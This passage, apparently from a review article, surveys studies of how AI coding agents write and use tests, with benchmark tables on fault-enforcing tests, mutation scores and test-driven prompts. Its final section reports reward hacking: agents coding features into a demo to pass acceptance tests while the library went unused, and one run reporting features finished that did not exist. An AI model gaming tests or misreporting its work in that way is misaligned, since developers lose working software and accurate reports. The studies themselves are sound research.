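| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. Each of these faults could be detected, because a model that could compare the faulty and correct code had already written a test that revealed it. Without the correct code, the loop ended with a fault-revealing test for fewer than one fault in twenty.

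In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a function raised an error when called with its default settings. The generated test passed only if the function raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests also required an error, but fault-enforcing tests remained more common even when the researchers excluded these.

The rates varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the fault-enforcing share is 8% to 26%.

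In Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's experiment without a feedback loop, fault-enforcing tests were only 1.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The imbalance is larger here, as one would expect when a loop keeps revising a test until it passes on faulty code. But the two studies also used different languages, models and kinds of fault, so the comparison can't show how much the loop contributed. Charoosaei and colleagues think the loop explains part of the gap and suggest repeating the experiment without requiring tests to pass.

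They also suggest that tools should report failing tests to developers as possible bugs. By their figures, 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed after six turns had found the planted fault, so a developer would have to examine seven to nine failing tests, on average, for each real fault.

### How long fault-enforcing tests last

Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether later work on a project would remove these tests by putting each planted fault back into the code after every later pull request. They followed some faults through as many as 49 pull requests and for up to 14 months. At each step, they ran the fault-enforcing test on the code with and without the fault.

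At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still protected their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because a developer had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven of the 2,480 tests, all in pandas, came to detect their fault, because changes elsewhere made the faulty code crash.

Tests written by the projects' own developers later detected 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

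The researchers then let faults build up, starting from one faulty pull request and adding a randomly chosen fault and its test at later pull requests in the project's history. By the end, the code contained 10 to 13 faults on average, and 24 in the longest case. Generated tests still protected 83% to 92% of them. The projects' own tests detected 14% to 30% of the faults individually. Tests that protected a fault when it was the only one in the code stopped doing so in at most 0.4% of runs once other faults were present.

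Charoosaei and colleagues call this a deliberately harsh stress test. The faults never existed in the real projects, so no user could report them and no developer could set out to fix them. The results show that ordinary changes rarely remove a fault-enforcing test by accident, but not how long one would survive after someone noticed the bug.

### Weak tests and missed bugs

Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the faults their tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. The researchers had also kept only faults that a model could detect, so tests may reveal real faults even less often. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen used real bugs and found a lower share of tests that enforced the fault, but their figures cover all the tests a model wrote rather than one test per fault.

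In both studies, weak tests were much more common than tests that enforced the fault. About 94% of the tests that passed on Zhao, Zhou and Cohen's faulty methods also passed on the fixed versions. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen therefore object to an earlier measure by Huang and colleagues, which counted every test that passed on faulty code as enforcing the fault.

Still, a model usually writes several tests for each method, and it takes only one fault-enforcing test for a developer to see a failure after fixing the bug. With faulty code in the prompt, the average model wrote at least one such test for 62 of the 318 methods, or about one in five. It was more common for the tests to miss the bug. For 273 methods, the average model wrote no test that exposed it.

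Both studies used models from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. They may be better at detecting when code contradicts its purpose, as Claude 4 Sonnet often did when it had to describe the method first. But the correlation between the two kinds of test gives some reason to doubt that better code reading alone will solve the problem.

A coding agent's own tests can be much less reliable when the existing code is already faulty. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and test their own work. When the agent's tests passed, the hidden tests for the new feature still failed 29% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded, and 76% of the time if it had failed. Some of the failures that followed a failed stage may come directly from the earlier fault or from harder tasks, but in either case the agent's tests had not exposed them.

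## Whether agents can write tests strong enough for what they build

An agent that builds a new program from a specification can't be misled by older code, but its test suite still needs a test for every requirement that would fail if the program broke that requirement. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents do this for whole applications.

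### 165 programs and their specifications

TestSuiteBench is a collection of 165 open-source command-line programs, including the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. The agent receives a specification of one program, typically about 5,600 words long, and writes a complete test suite without seeing the program or its code.

Developers' documentation was too sketchy for this, so Egashira and colleagues based the specifications on tests instead. An earlier benchmark had supplied reference tests for each program, with a median of 679. A coding agent drafted a specification covering all the behaviour that those tests check. Agents then tried to build the program and write tests from the draft, and an agent corrected the draft whenever its wording had caused a failure. This continued until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among generated tests.

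Agents also made an average of 74 mutants of each program. Each mutant breaks one requirement and is meant to fail one particular reference test, and the researchers preferred mutants that few other tests caught. Of the mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test.

The prompt told the agents that their suites would face mutation testing and had to kill any mutant that broke the specification. A test is valid here if it passes on the correct program, and only valid tests can kill a mutant. In separate runs, the same models built each program from its specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the results:

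| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Its tests that were valid | Reference tests its programs passed | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
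| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the study doesn't show how many of the agents' own mistakes their test suites would have caught. The researchers ran the suites on mutants of the original program, not on the programs the agents had built. The agents' own mistakes may be easier to detect than the mutants. On a program with 679 reference tests, a pass rate of 91.8% leaves about 56 failing tests, while a typical mutant fails just one.

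The validity scores are encouraging for self-checking. With a specification this precise, 96% of Opus's tests expected the right result, so misreadings of the specification probably explain little of what its suites missed. But at that rate, about 24 tests in a suite of 600 would fail on a correct program, and an agent would have to recognise that those tests were wrong.

### Why so many mutants survived

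An agent that is unsure what a program should do might leave out tests that could be wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program along with the specification, so it could run the program to find the expected result for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear requirements were not what kept the score low.

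Small suites explain part of the problem. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and a random fifth of the reference tests would catch only about a fifth of the mutants that just one reference test kills. But Opus wrote only about 9% fewer. With a random 9% of the reference tests removed, the rest would still kill at least 91% of the mutants on average. Opus's suites killed 55%, so most of their misses must come from which cases they tested and how they checked the results.

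One example comes from ast-grep, a program that searches source code for a pattern. Its specification allows the `run` command to take several files, and one mutant ignores the second file:

| Files given to `run` | Correct program | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| One | Searches it | Searches it |
| Two | Searches both | Searches only the first |

Opus wrote a test with two files and killed the mutant. Sol's test used one file, on which the mutant and the original program behave identically. Egashira and colleagues found that test suites commonly have this gap, testing the main function but omitting combinations of inputs and edge cases.

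Tests can catch some mutants only by meeting several conditions at once. Another mutant of ast-grep misses `await` expressions in JavaScript, but only when the user doesn't name a file to search. Opus tested `await` in Python and other patterns in JavaScript, always on a named file, so no test met all three conditions.

In other cases the input was right but the assertion was too loose. One mutant produces a script for the Zsh command shell instead of Elvish. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the Zsh script passed.

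Raising Sol's reasoning setting from low to very high increased its mutation score from 31% to 47% and the cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40. Opus tried, unprompted, to make its own mutants for 33 of the 165 programs, while Sol never did. Mutation feedback could strengthen suites like these, but an agent with only a specification must first write a program to mutate.

Combining test suites from different models helps only modestly. Egashira and colleagues compared the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 12,130 mutants. Pooling the three suites raised the share killed from 54% for Opus alone to 59%. All three suites killed the same 25% of mutants, and 41% survived all three. If the models had missed mutants independently, these shares would have been about 8% and 18%. Some of this overlap arises because certain mutants are hard for any tester to catch, but it also fits the evidence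 that different models make correlated errors.

### How much the score depends on the mutants

A mutation score of 55% means little unless we know how hard the mutants are to kill. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 write tests for reported bugs in Python projects. On average, the tests killed 71% of mutants made by fixed rules but only 40% of mutants made by an agent, which had studied each project and imitated mistakes that models often make. Sun and colleagues then kept only mutants that had survived more than three of ten trial test suites. Most of the difference between the models appeared only on the harder mutants. Six of the seven models scored 72% to 75% on the rule-based mutants but 33% to 64% on the agent's.

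Egashira and colleagues also selected mutants that were hard to catch. Their refinement raised the share of mutants caught by exactly one reference test from 32% to 73%. A real mistake can break several behaviours, which makes it easier to notice. The mutants also cover only a sample of the requirements and may not resemble the bugs that programmers or agents introduce. For these reasons, the suites might catch more than 55% of ordinary bugs.

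In other ways the benchmark is easier than real work, because few projects have such detailed specifications. When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' documentation, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, because testers can't reliably check requirements that the documentation leaves out. The benchmark also treats whatever the original program does as correct, so any bugs in that program become required behaviour.

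Stronger models have appeared since the study. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* gives a rough idea of the trend on an easier problem, in which an agent adds missing tests to an existing project whose code it can read and run. The tests must pass, fail when the relevant code is removed, and cover every behaviour that experts listed as essential. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67% of the 90 tasks, Opus 5 solved 62% and the older Opus 4.6 solved 37%. The margins of error are five to seven points, and Scale Labs revised the tasks in July, so small differences mean little, but agents have clearly improved. Removing the code is a much cruder change than TestSuiteBench's mutants, so agents may have improved more slowly at catching those mutants.

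### Checks that are too loose or too strict

TestSuiteBench has one correct program for each specification, so it can't detect a test that would reject a different correct program. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests for this. In each of its 291 tasks, an agent received one requirement and an existing project, wrote checks that could apply to any input, and chose inputs to run them on. The researchers then ran the checks on a version of the code that broke the requirement and on several correct versions that differed in ways the requirement left open.

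The four agents detected between 65% and 82% of the faulty versions. But in 15% to 27% of tasks, their checks rejected a correct version because they tested for something that wasn't in the requirement. For the shipping function, such a check might reject a charge of 0.0 because the original code returned 0. The best agent avoided both kinds of error in 63% of tasks.

In this study, loose or overly strict checks caused more failures than poorly chosen inputs. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the fault, about three quarters of the faults that Opus 5 had missed still went undetected, compared with about a third for GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding probably differs from TestSuiteBench's because each task here names a single requirement, so the agent doesn't have to find hundreds of things to test in a long document.

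On 100 of the tasks, the researchers also tried giving the agent the faulty version as the existing code, with an instruction to follow the requirement rather than the code. The table shows how each result changed:

| Model | Detects the faulty version | Rejects the original correct version | Makes neither kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
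| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Faulty code therefore still misleads models released in mid-2026, even when they are given the requirement. When a check failed on the faulty code, Opus and GLM usually decided that the check was wrong, so their final checks often passed the faulty code. Sol and DeepSeek usually decided that the code was wrong, and their checks continued to detect the fault. But those checks also tested for things that were not in the requirement, so they rejected the correct version more often.

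High coverage can hide such problems. *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) had seven frontier agents write tests for 78 Python projects with recorded defects. The tests covered 80% of the changed code, and 91% passed on the current version. But the fail-to-pass rate, a measure of fault-revealing tests, was only 26%.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

In all these benchmarks, the agent's task is to write tests. In everyday work, a developer more often asks for a feature or a bug fix, and the agent decides how much to test it. Several studies have examined the results using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

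Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 532 pull requests in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed its tests. The researchers could measure coverage for 213 merged pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where an agent had changed the tests, they ran the suite with and without those changes:

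| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| All measured pull requests: changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes: coverage of changed lines without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| The same pull requests: coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these pull requests in which the agent's tests added coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 65% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the lines the agent changed. For those pull requests, a passing suite shows only that the rest of the program still works.

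The agents' tests added no coverage in most of the pull requests that included them, but for different reasons in the two languages. In Java, existing tests already covered every changed line in 42% of these cases. In Python, that was true of only 8%, and about three quarters contained new tests that didn't run the changed lines. That figure is surprisingly high, and some of those tests may not have worked properly in the researchers' rebuilt versions of the projects.

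Error handling was the weakest area, as it was in the study by Shi and colleagues. In Python, 81% of the lines that agents added to error handlers were not run by any test. The figure for Java was 86%, but from only 43 lines. The results cover only merged pull requests in projects that the researchers could build, and the Java projects were smaller than average.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests for assertions. They counted an assertion as strong if it compared a result with an expected value or checked for particular contents, a type or an error, and as weak if it checked only that something exists or is true. They found only weak assertions, or none, in 80% of the changes.

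The overall figure probably understates how strong the tests are. An agent that edits an existing test may leave a strong assertion in place without adding another, and the search would miss it. Newly created files give a fairer measure because everything in them is new. The share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex produced 65% of the pull requests, so its results weigh most heavily in the overall figure.

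The type of task also seems to affect how often agents write strong checks. Banik and colleagues found them in 26% of test-file changes made for bug fixes, but in only 18% of those made for new features. Their search doesn't assess whether a strong check is correct, so a test that requires faulty behavior can count as strong.

People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared about 180,000 test files from agents' pull requests with about 25,000 from people's. It rated 85% of the assertions in the agents' files as strong, compared with 88% in the people's. These percentages are far higher than those in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, partly because they count individual assertions in complete files, so a change that adds no assertion doesn't lower them. The agents' files included nearly twice as many kinds of edge case, such as zero or an empty list.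 They also contained more code that could make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as code that reads files or uses random numbers.

The comparison between agents and people is only approximate. Jhanglani and colleagues could not classify 12% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1% of the people's, a gap large enough to reverse the small difference in strong assertions. People may also have written some of the tests credited to agents, because an agent's pull request may modify a file that was largely written by people.

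## Whether writing tests makes agents solve more tasks

Tests too weak to show that a finished program is correct may still help an agent while it works. Running one can reproduce a reported bug, show what a function returns, or reveal a mistake while the agent can still fix it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recommends putting "Use red/green TDD" in the prompt as a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results". TDD is test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test, watches it fail (red), and then writes the code that makes it pass (green). Several recent studies have checked whether testing helps agents by giving them the same tasks with more or less of it.

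### Five thousand attempts at 500 issues

The largest of these studies uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and solves the task if its change passes hidden tests of both the issue and the project's existing behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first examined 3,000 public runs by six models in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. All six used a simple harness that lets the model run shell commands and includes only brief advice to test edge cases.

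| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote test files and solved nearly as many tasks as the best model, while the two models that nearly always wrote them solved far fewer. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show whether writing tests helps any one of them. Comparing a model's successes with its failures doesn't show this either. Agents ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.5 times on average) than on issues they solved (4.8 times), probably because harder issues take more attempts.

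Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore changed the prompt and ran four of the models again on all 500 tasks. They told two models to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none:

| Model and instruction | Tasks on which it started or stopped writing test files | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9% |
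| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 37% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 68% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 75% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −33% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. Without new test files, Kimi used about half as much input and solved 13 fewer tasks. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

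The results don't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. Both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks, and Kimi's interval includes a loss of up to 6.4 points, or 32 tasks. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek went from writing test files to writing none, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. But it had a net gain of 12 on the remaining tasks, and grouping tasks by what the agent happened to do is less reliable than comparing the overall totals.

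Agents in the experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues could also still run the project's existing tests or type a short check directly into the command line, neither of which counted as writing a test. The results therefore concern only what new test files add to other checks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, suggests that how a harness organises testing may matter more than the model's own tendency to write tests. For example, a harness might run the tests after each edit and make the agent try again if they fail. The simple harness used by Chen, Peng and colleagues had no such feature.

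### Printing values instead of checking them

The test files themselves suggest why removing them made so little difference. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted two kinds of statement in the files from the five models that wrote enough of them. For the shipping function, the two would look like this:

```python
print(shipping(50))          # shows the charge
assert shipping(50) == 0     # checks the charge
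```

The agents' test files contained 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. Most of the prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object. Agents seem to have used the files largely to see what the code did.

An agent that prints a value doesn't have to state the expected result first, so it has to notice for itself that a charge of 5 for an order of 50 is wrong. A file of prints also can't catch later mistakes, because it can't fail when someone changes the charge. The researchers counted statements but did not trace which outputs led an agent to change its code, so it is unclear how much looking at the printed values helped.

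### Fixing bugs without running the code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, restricted agents much further. They chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from a related set, SWE-bench Lite. In one condition, agents could run whatever they liked. In another, the prompt told them not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left out the other software that the projects need in order to run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

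| Agent and model | Lite, no running | Lite, free to run | Verified, no running | Verified, free to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7% | 6% | 13% | 14% |

Being free to run code added 1.25 points on average for Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when told not to run code. It sometimes ignored that instruction, but it got a usable test result only about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five times when it was free to run tests. When the researchers blocked the commands on the Verified tasks, Claude Code solved 63 of 100. There were too few tasks to rule out a difference of several points, and only one of the six comparisons met the researchers' formal standard for equivalence.

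Claude Code and Codex often didn't need the feedback. They edited the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, and they finished 54% to 66% of tasks with a single edit. SWE-bench's projects are popular and their fixes are public, so a model may already know roughly what a fix looks like. Lin and colleagues found that 24% of Claude Code's fixes and 1% of Codex's were identical across the two conditions. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation, but a model could still need more feedback on private code it has never seen.

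Between 81% and 100% of these two agents' failed fixes had passed the agent's own checks. By the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a pass was weak evidence that a fix was correct. Only 11% of the failed fixes from OpenCode's weaker model had passed its own checks, so it usually had a warning but couldn't repair the code. It did best when the prompt allowed a single test run, solving 14% of the Lite tasks and 17% of the Verified ones. This was because the output of repeated runs filled up the limited amount of text it could take in.

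### Self-debugging on small functions

On small, self-contained functions, a model's own tests can do clear harm. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write a program and ten tests from each task description. If the program failed any test, the model saw the input, the expected result and the actual result, and revised the program. This could happen twice. The researchers also ran the loop with the problem set's own trusted tests, and in a third version they showed the model how the program's variables changed at each step, without an expected result or a verdict. These are the shares of HumanEval problems solved, judged by an extended set of hidden tests:

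| Model | First attempt | After using its own tests | After using trusted tests | After seeing variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.4% | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |

All four models did worse with their own tests and better with trusted ones, so they could use feedback when it was correct. Their own tests hurt because some of them rejected correct programs. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected results were correct, but only 59% of its test sets had no errors, and one wrong test is enough to make the model revise a correct program.

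GPT-4o's first programs were correct for about 92 in 100 problems, judged by the original HumanEval tests. If wrong tests are spread evenly, 41% of those 92 programs, or about 38, will fail at least one wrong test. The other eight programs are incorrect. Even if all eight also fail, more than four in five failing programs will be correct, and a model that acts on these failures will break more programs than it fixes.

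Writing tests helps more when the first attempt is usually wrong. On medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o solved 33% at first and 38% after two rounds of feedback. It reached 40% when it was told only that its program was wrong, which kept wrong expected results in the tests from misleading it. On the easy problems, detailed feedback still made it slightly worse. Over the whole set, GPT-4o gained two to three percentage points, and none of the other three models improved. This may partly explain why AgentCoder's tests helped the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval, since more of that model's test failures reflected real errors in its code.

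Seeing the variables did less harm than seeing test failures, and it also raised all four models' LiveCodeBench scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points. These small gains fit the way later agents use their test files, since a printed value gives the model information about the code without marking a correct program as wrong.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) uses several generated tests in each round, partly to keep the model from changing the code to suit just one of them.

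A model's skill at writing tests also matters. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), models repaired code after a change in a library it used, and tests decided which repairs to accept. Tests by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of the wrong repairs, compared with 7% for a separate test writer with the same instructions. Two models' tests let through about a third of the models' own wrong repairs, but much of this came from tasks on which a model had written no valid test, rather than from the shared mistakes described earlier. On tasks where a model had at least one valid test, its tests let through 16% of its own wrong repairs and 19% of other models', so they were no worse at catching the model's own errors.

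### From small functions to whole repositories

On whole projects, the self-debugging loop has also been less harmful, but not much more useful. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a fix and a test for each of 449 tasks. For 229 tasks, the fix passed the test on the first try, although 50 of those fixes failed the hidden tests. For the other 220, a loop showed the model the failure and let it revise the fix or the test up to 15 times.

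The loop made 22 more fixes pass, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the remaining eight had been correct before the loop started, and the loop broke two other correct fixes, leaving a net gain of five tasks out of 449. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that this result comes from one loop and doesn't show that refining code with tests always makes it worse.

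Several differences help to explain why tests changed results less here than on small functions:

- A test for a small function needs only an input and an expected result, while a test for a bug in a large project may need a particular configuration or sequence of events. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents' attempts to reproduce a reported bug triggered it only about 40% of the time. A test that never triggers the bug gives no warning if the fix is wrong.
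- Large projects already have tests with expected results that people chose, so an agent's new tests add less.
- In the self-debugging experiment, every failed test led to a request to revise the program. A coding agent can decide that the test is wrong, or ignore it and print some values instead.
- The agents in the two larger SWE-bench studies mostly used models from late 2025, which may be better at recognising a bad test than GPT-4o was.

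None of these experiments varied the four factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

Giving an agent the right tests can help more. *TDFlow* (2025) reports that an agent system solved 88.8% of SWE-bench Lite when it received the human-written tests that are normally hidden. The score is that high partly because the same tests determine it. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude the hidden tests for the issue, the number of tasks solved rose only from 229 to 243. Of the fixes that passed the revealed tests, 6% broke something else in the project.

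### Telling agents how to test

Developers who want better tests often name a testing method in the prompt. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu (September 2026) compared 26 prompts that asked Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. The default prompt gave no advice about testing, while others added a line such as "Use property-based testing". Luu ran each prompt about 80 times at each of two effort levels and compared how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

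No prompt did dramatically better than the others. The default did better than average, and agents mostly applied the named methods superficially:

| Instruction | What agents usually did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | Wrote ordinary tests | Above average |
| Test-driven development | Wrote about twice as many tests, which often missed the hard cases | Below average |
| Mutation testing | Wrote ordinary tests and made a few changes to the code | Close to average, below the default |
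| Differential testing | Wrote the same logic twice, with the same bugs | Third from last |
| Lean 4, a proof language | Proved simple arithmetic facts, away from the risky code | Below average |
| Property-based testing | Checked simple rules on random inputs, which sometimes found bugs | Above average |

Agents rarely did real mutation testing even when told to, so we can conclude little from this result about the mutation loops described earlier. Differential testing ranked low, which fits the evidence on shared mistakes.

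Agents that wrote more tests did not necessarily choose better inputs. Zstd can split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed them up. One agent recognized that the order of bits was a risk, but tested it with a sequence that reads the same in both directions. These are weak tests, like the one that gives the shipping function an order of 80.

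A short set of instructions that Luu wrote for the experiment scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes and other possible readings of the specification before writing code, and to choose inputs on which those readings give different results. For the shipping function, an order of 50 is such an input. The instructions also asked for an independent check in a fresh context, but agents almost never did this. Luu warns against relying on the exact ranking. A joke prompt, "Make no mistakes", also scored slightly above the default.

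Luu found much the same pattern with 40 runs per prompt on IMAP, an email protocol. Agents wrote tests under every prompt, including the default, so the experiment compares ways of asking for tests and can't show how agents would do without writing any.

A much smaller experiment at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, *TDD inside the agent loop*, also found no clear benefit from TDD. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small business programs with and without it, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the results without knowing which had used TDD. The TDD versions ranked slightly lower overall and used roughly 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, though much of that was text the model had already processed, which costs less. Their mutation scores were no better. One TDD version had a fault-enforcing test, which protected a bug that added a number of employees to a total in dollars. Opus's explanation for the lower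 ranking was that agents without TDD planned the whole program first, while TDD agents worked one test at a time and left out behaviour they hadn't thought to test.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tried TDD instructions on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a small open model, and then added a list showing which existing tests relate to which files:

| | No advice | TDD instructions | TDD and a list of relevant tests |
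|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Previously passing tests that the fixes broke | 6.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Fixes that broke at least one such test | 30% | 33% | 33% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check more than they need a procedure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the list did not reduce the share of fixes that broke something. In the second row, four fixes made with TDD instructions caused 683 of the 799 broken tests, so the figures can't show that TDD makes a typical fix more harmful.

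The clearest result in favour of test-driven work comes from building whole web applications. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), two agents using the model MiniMax M3 built 20 applications with and without several test-driven workflows, and every workflow raised both agents' average scores. The workflows organised the testing instead of leaving it to a line in the prompt. Qwen3.5 did not benefit when it both wrote the application and judged the tests, because its verdicts were unreliable.

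## What happens when agents work to pass the checks

The self-written tests described so far failed because the agent misread the task, chose weak inputs or copied a fault from existing code. Tests can also mislead because the agent works to pass them. Sion and April point out that when passing the suite ends the loop, the suite acts as a reward. It checks only a few of a program's possible inputs, which means far more programs pass it than meet the specification, and any of them will end the loop. The problem arises even if someone else wrote the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

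### A library that the demo doesn't use

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a Microsoft software library in a different web framework. A software library is code that other programs can reuse, and this one provides an interactive table for web pages. They gave the agents the original code as the specification and asked for reusable components rather than a single demonstration page.

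The acceptance suite had 222 tests, which operated the table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original. The tests ran on a demo application because a library needs a program to use it. Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, worked in GitHub's Copilot agent and made three attempts under each of three conditions. Agents with access to the tests could run them at any time and saw each test's name and result, but not its code.

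| Access to the acceptance tests | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs in which the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Yes, "as a development aid, not as the goal" | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Yes, without that advice | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the acceptance tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own tests, but these didn't operate the table in a browser, where most of the missing behaviour would have shown. One agent considered a browser test and decided against it. These agents also stopped early. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the acceptance tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, so some of the higher scores with the tests may reflect more work.

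With the tests, scores were nearly perfect, but in 7 of the 12 runs the agent had written at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo. The library's version was missing or unused. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, and its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished.

The same thing could happen with the shipping function. Suppose the shop wants a module that its website and phone app can share, but the tests only check the charge on the website's checkout page. An agent could pass every test by writing the rule into that page, where the app couldn't use it.

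Ma and colleagues first read the code to see which parts of each library the demo called. To confirm the result, they disabled one part at a time, replacing its main method with code that does nothing, and reran the tests for that function. If the demo relied on the library, some of the tests should fail:

| Part of the library disabled | Did the demo call it? | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
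|---|---|---|---|
| Column resizing (Claude) | Yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Keyboard navigation (Claude) | Yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Keyboard navigation (GPT) | Yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| Column resizing (GPT) | No | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |

They disabled each of the 12 parts that existed but seemed unused, and no test result changed. In effect, each disabled part was a large mutant that survived every relevant test.

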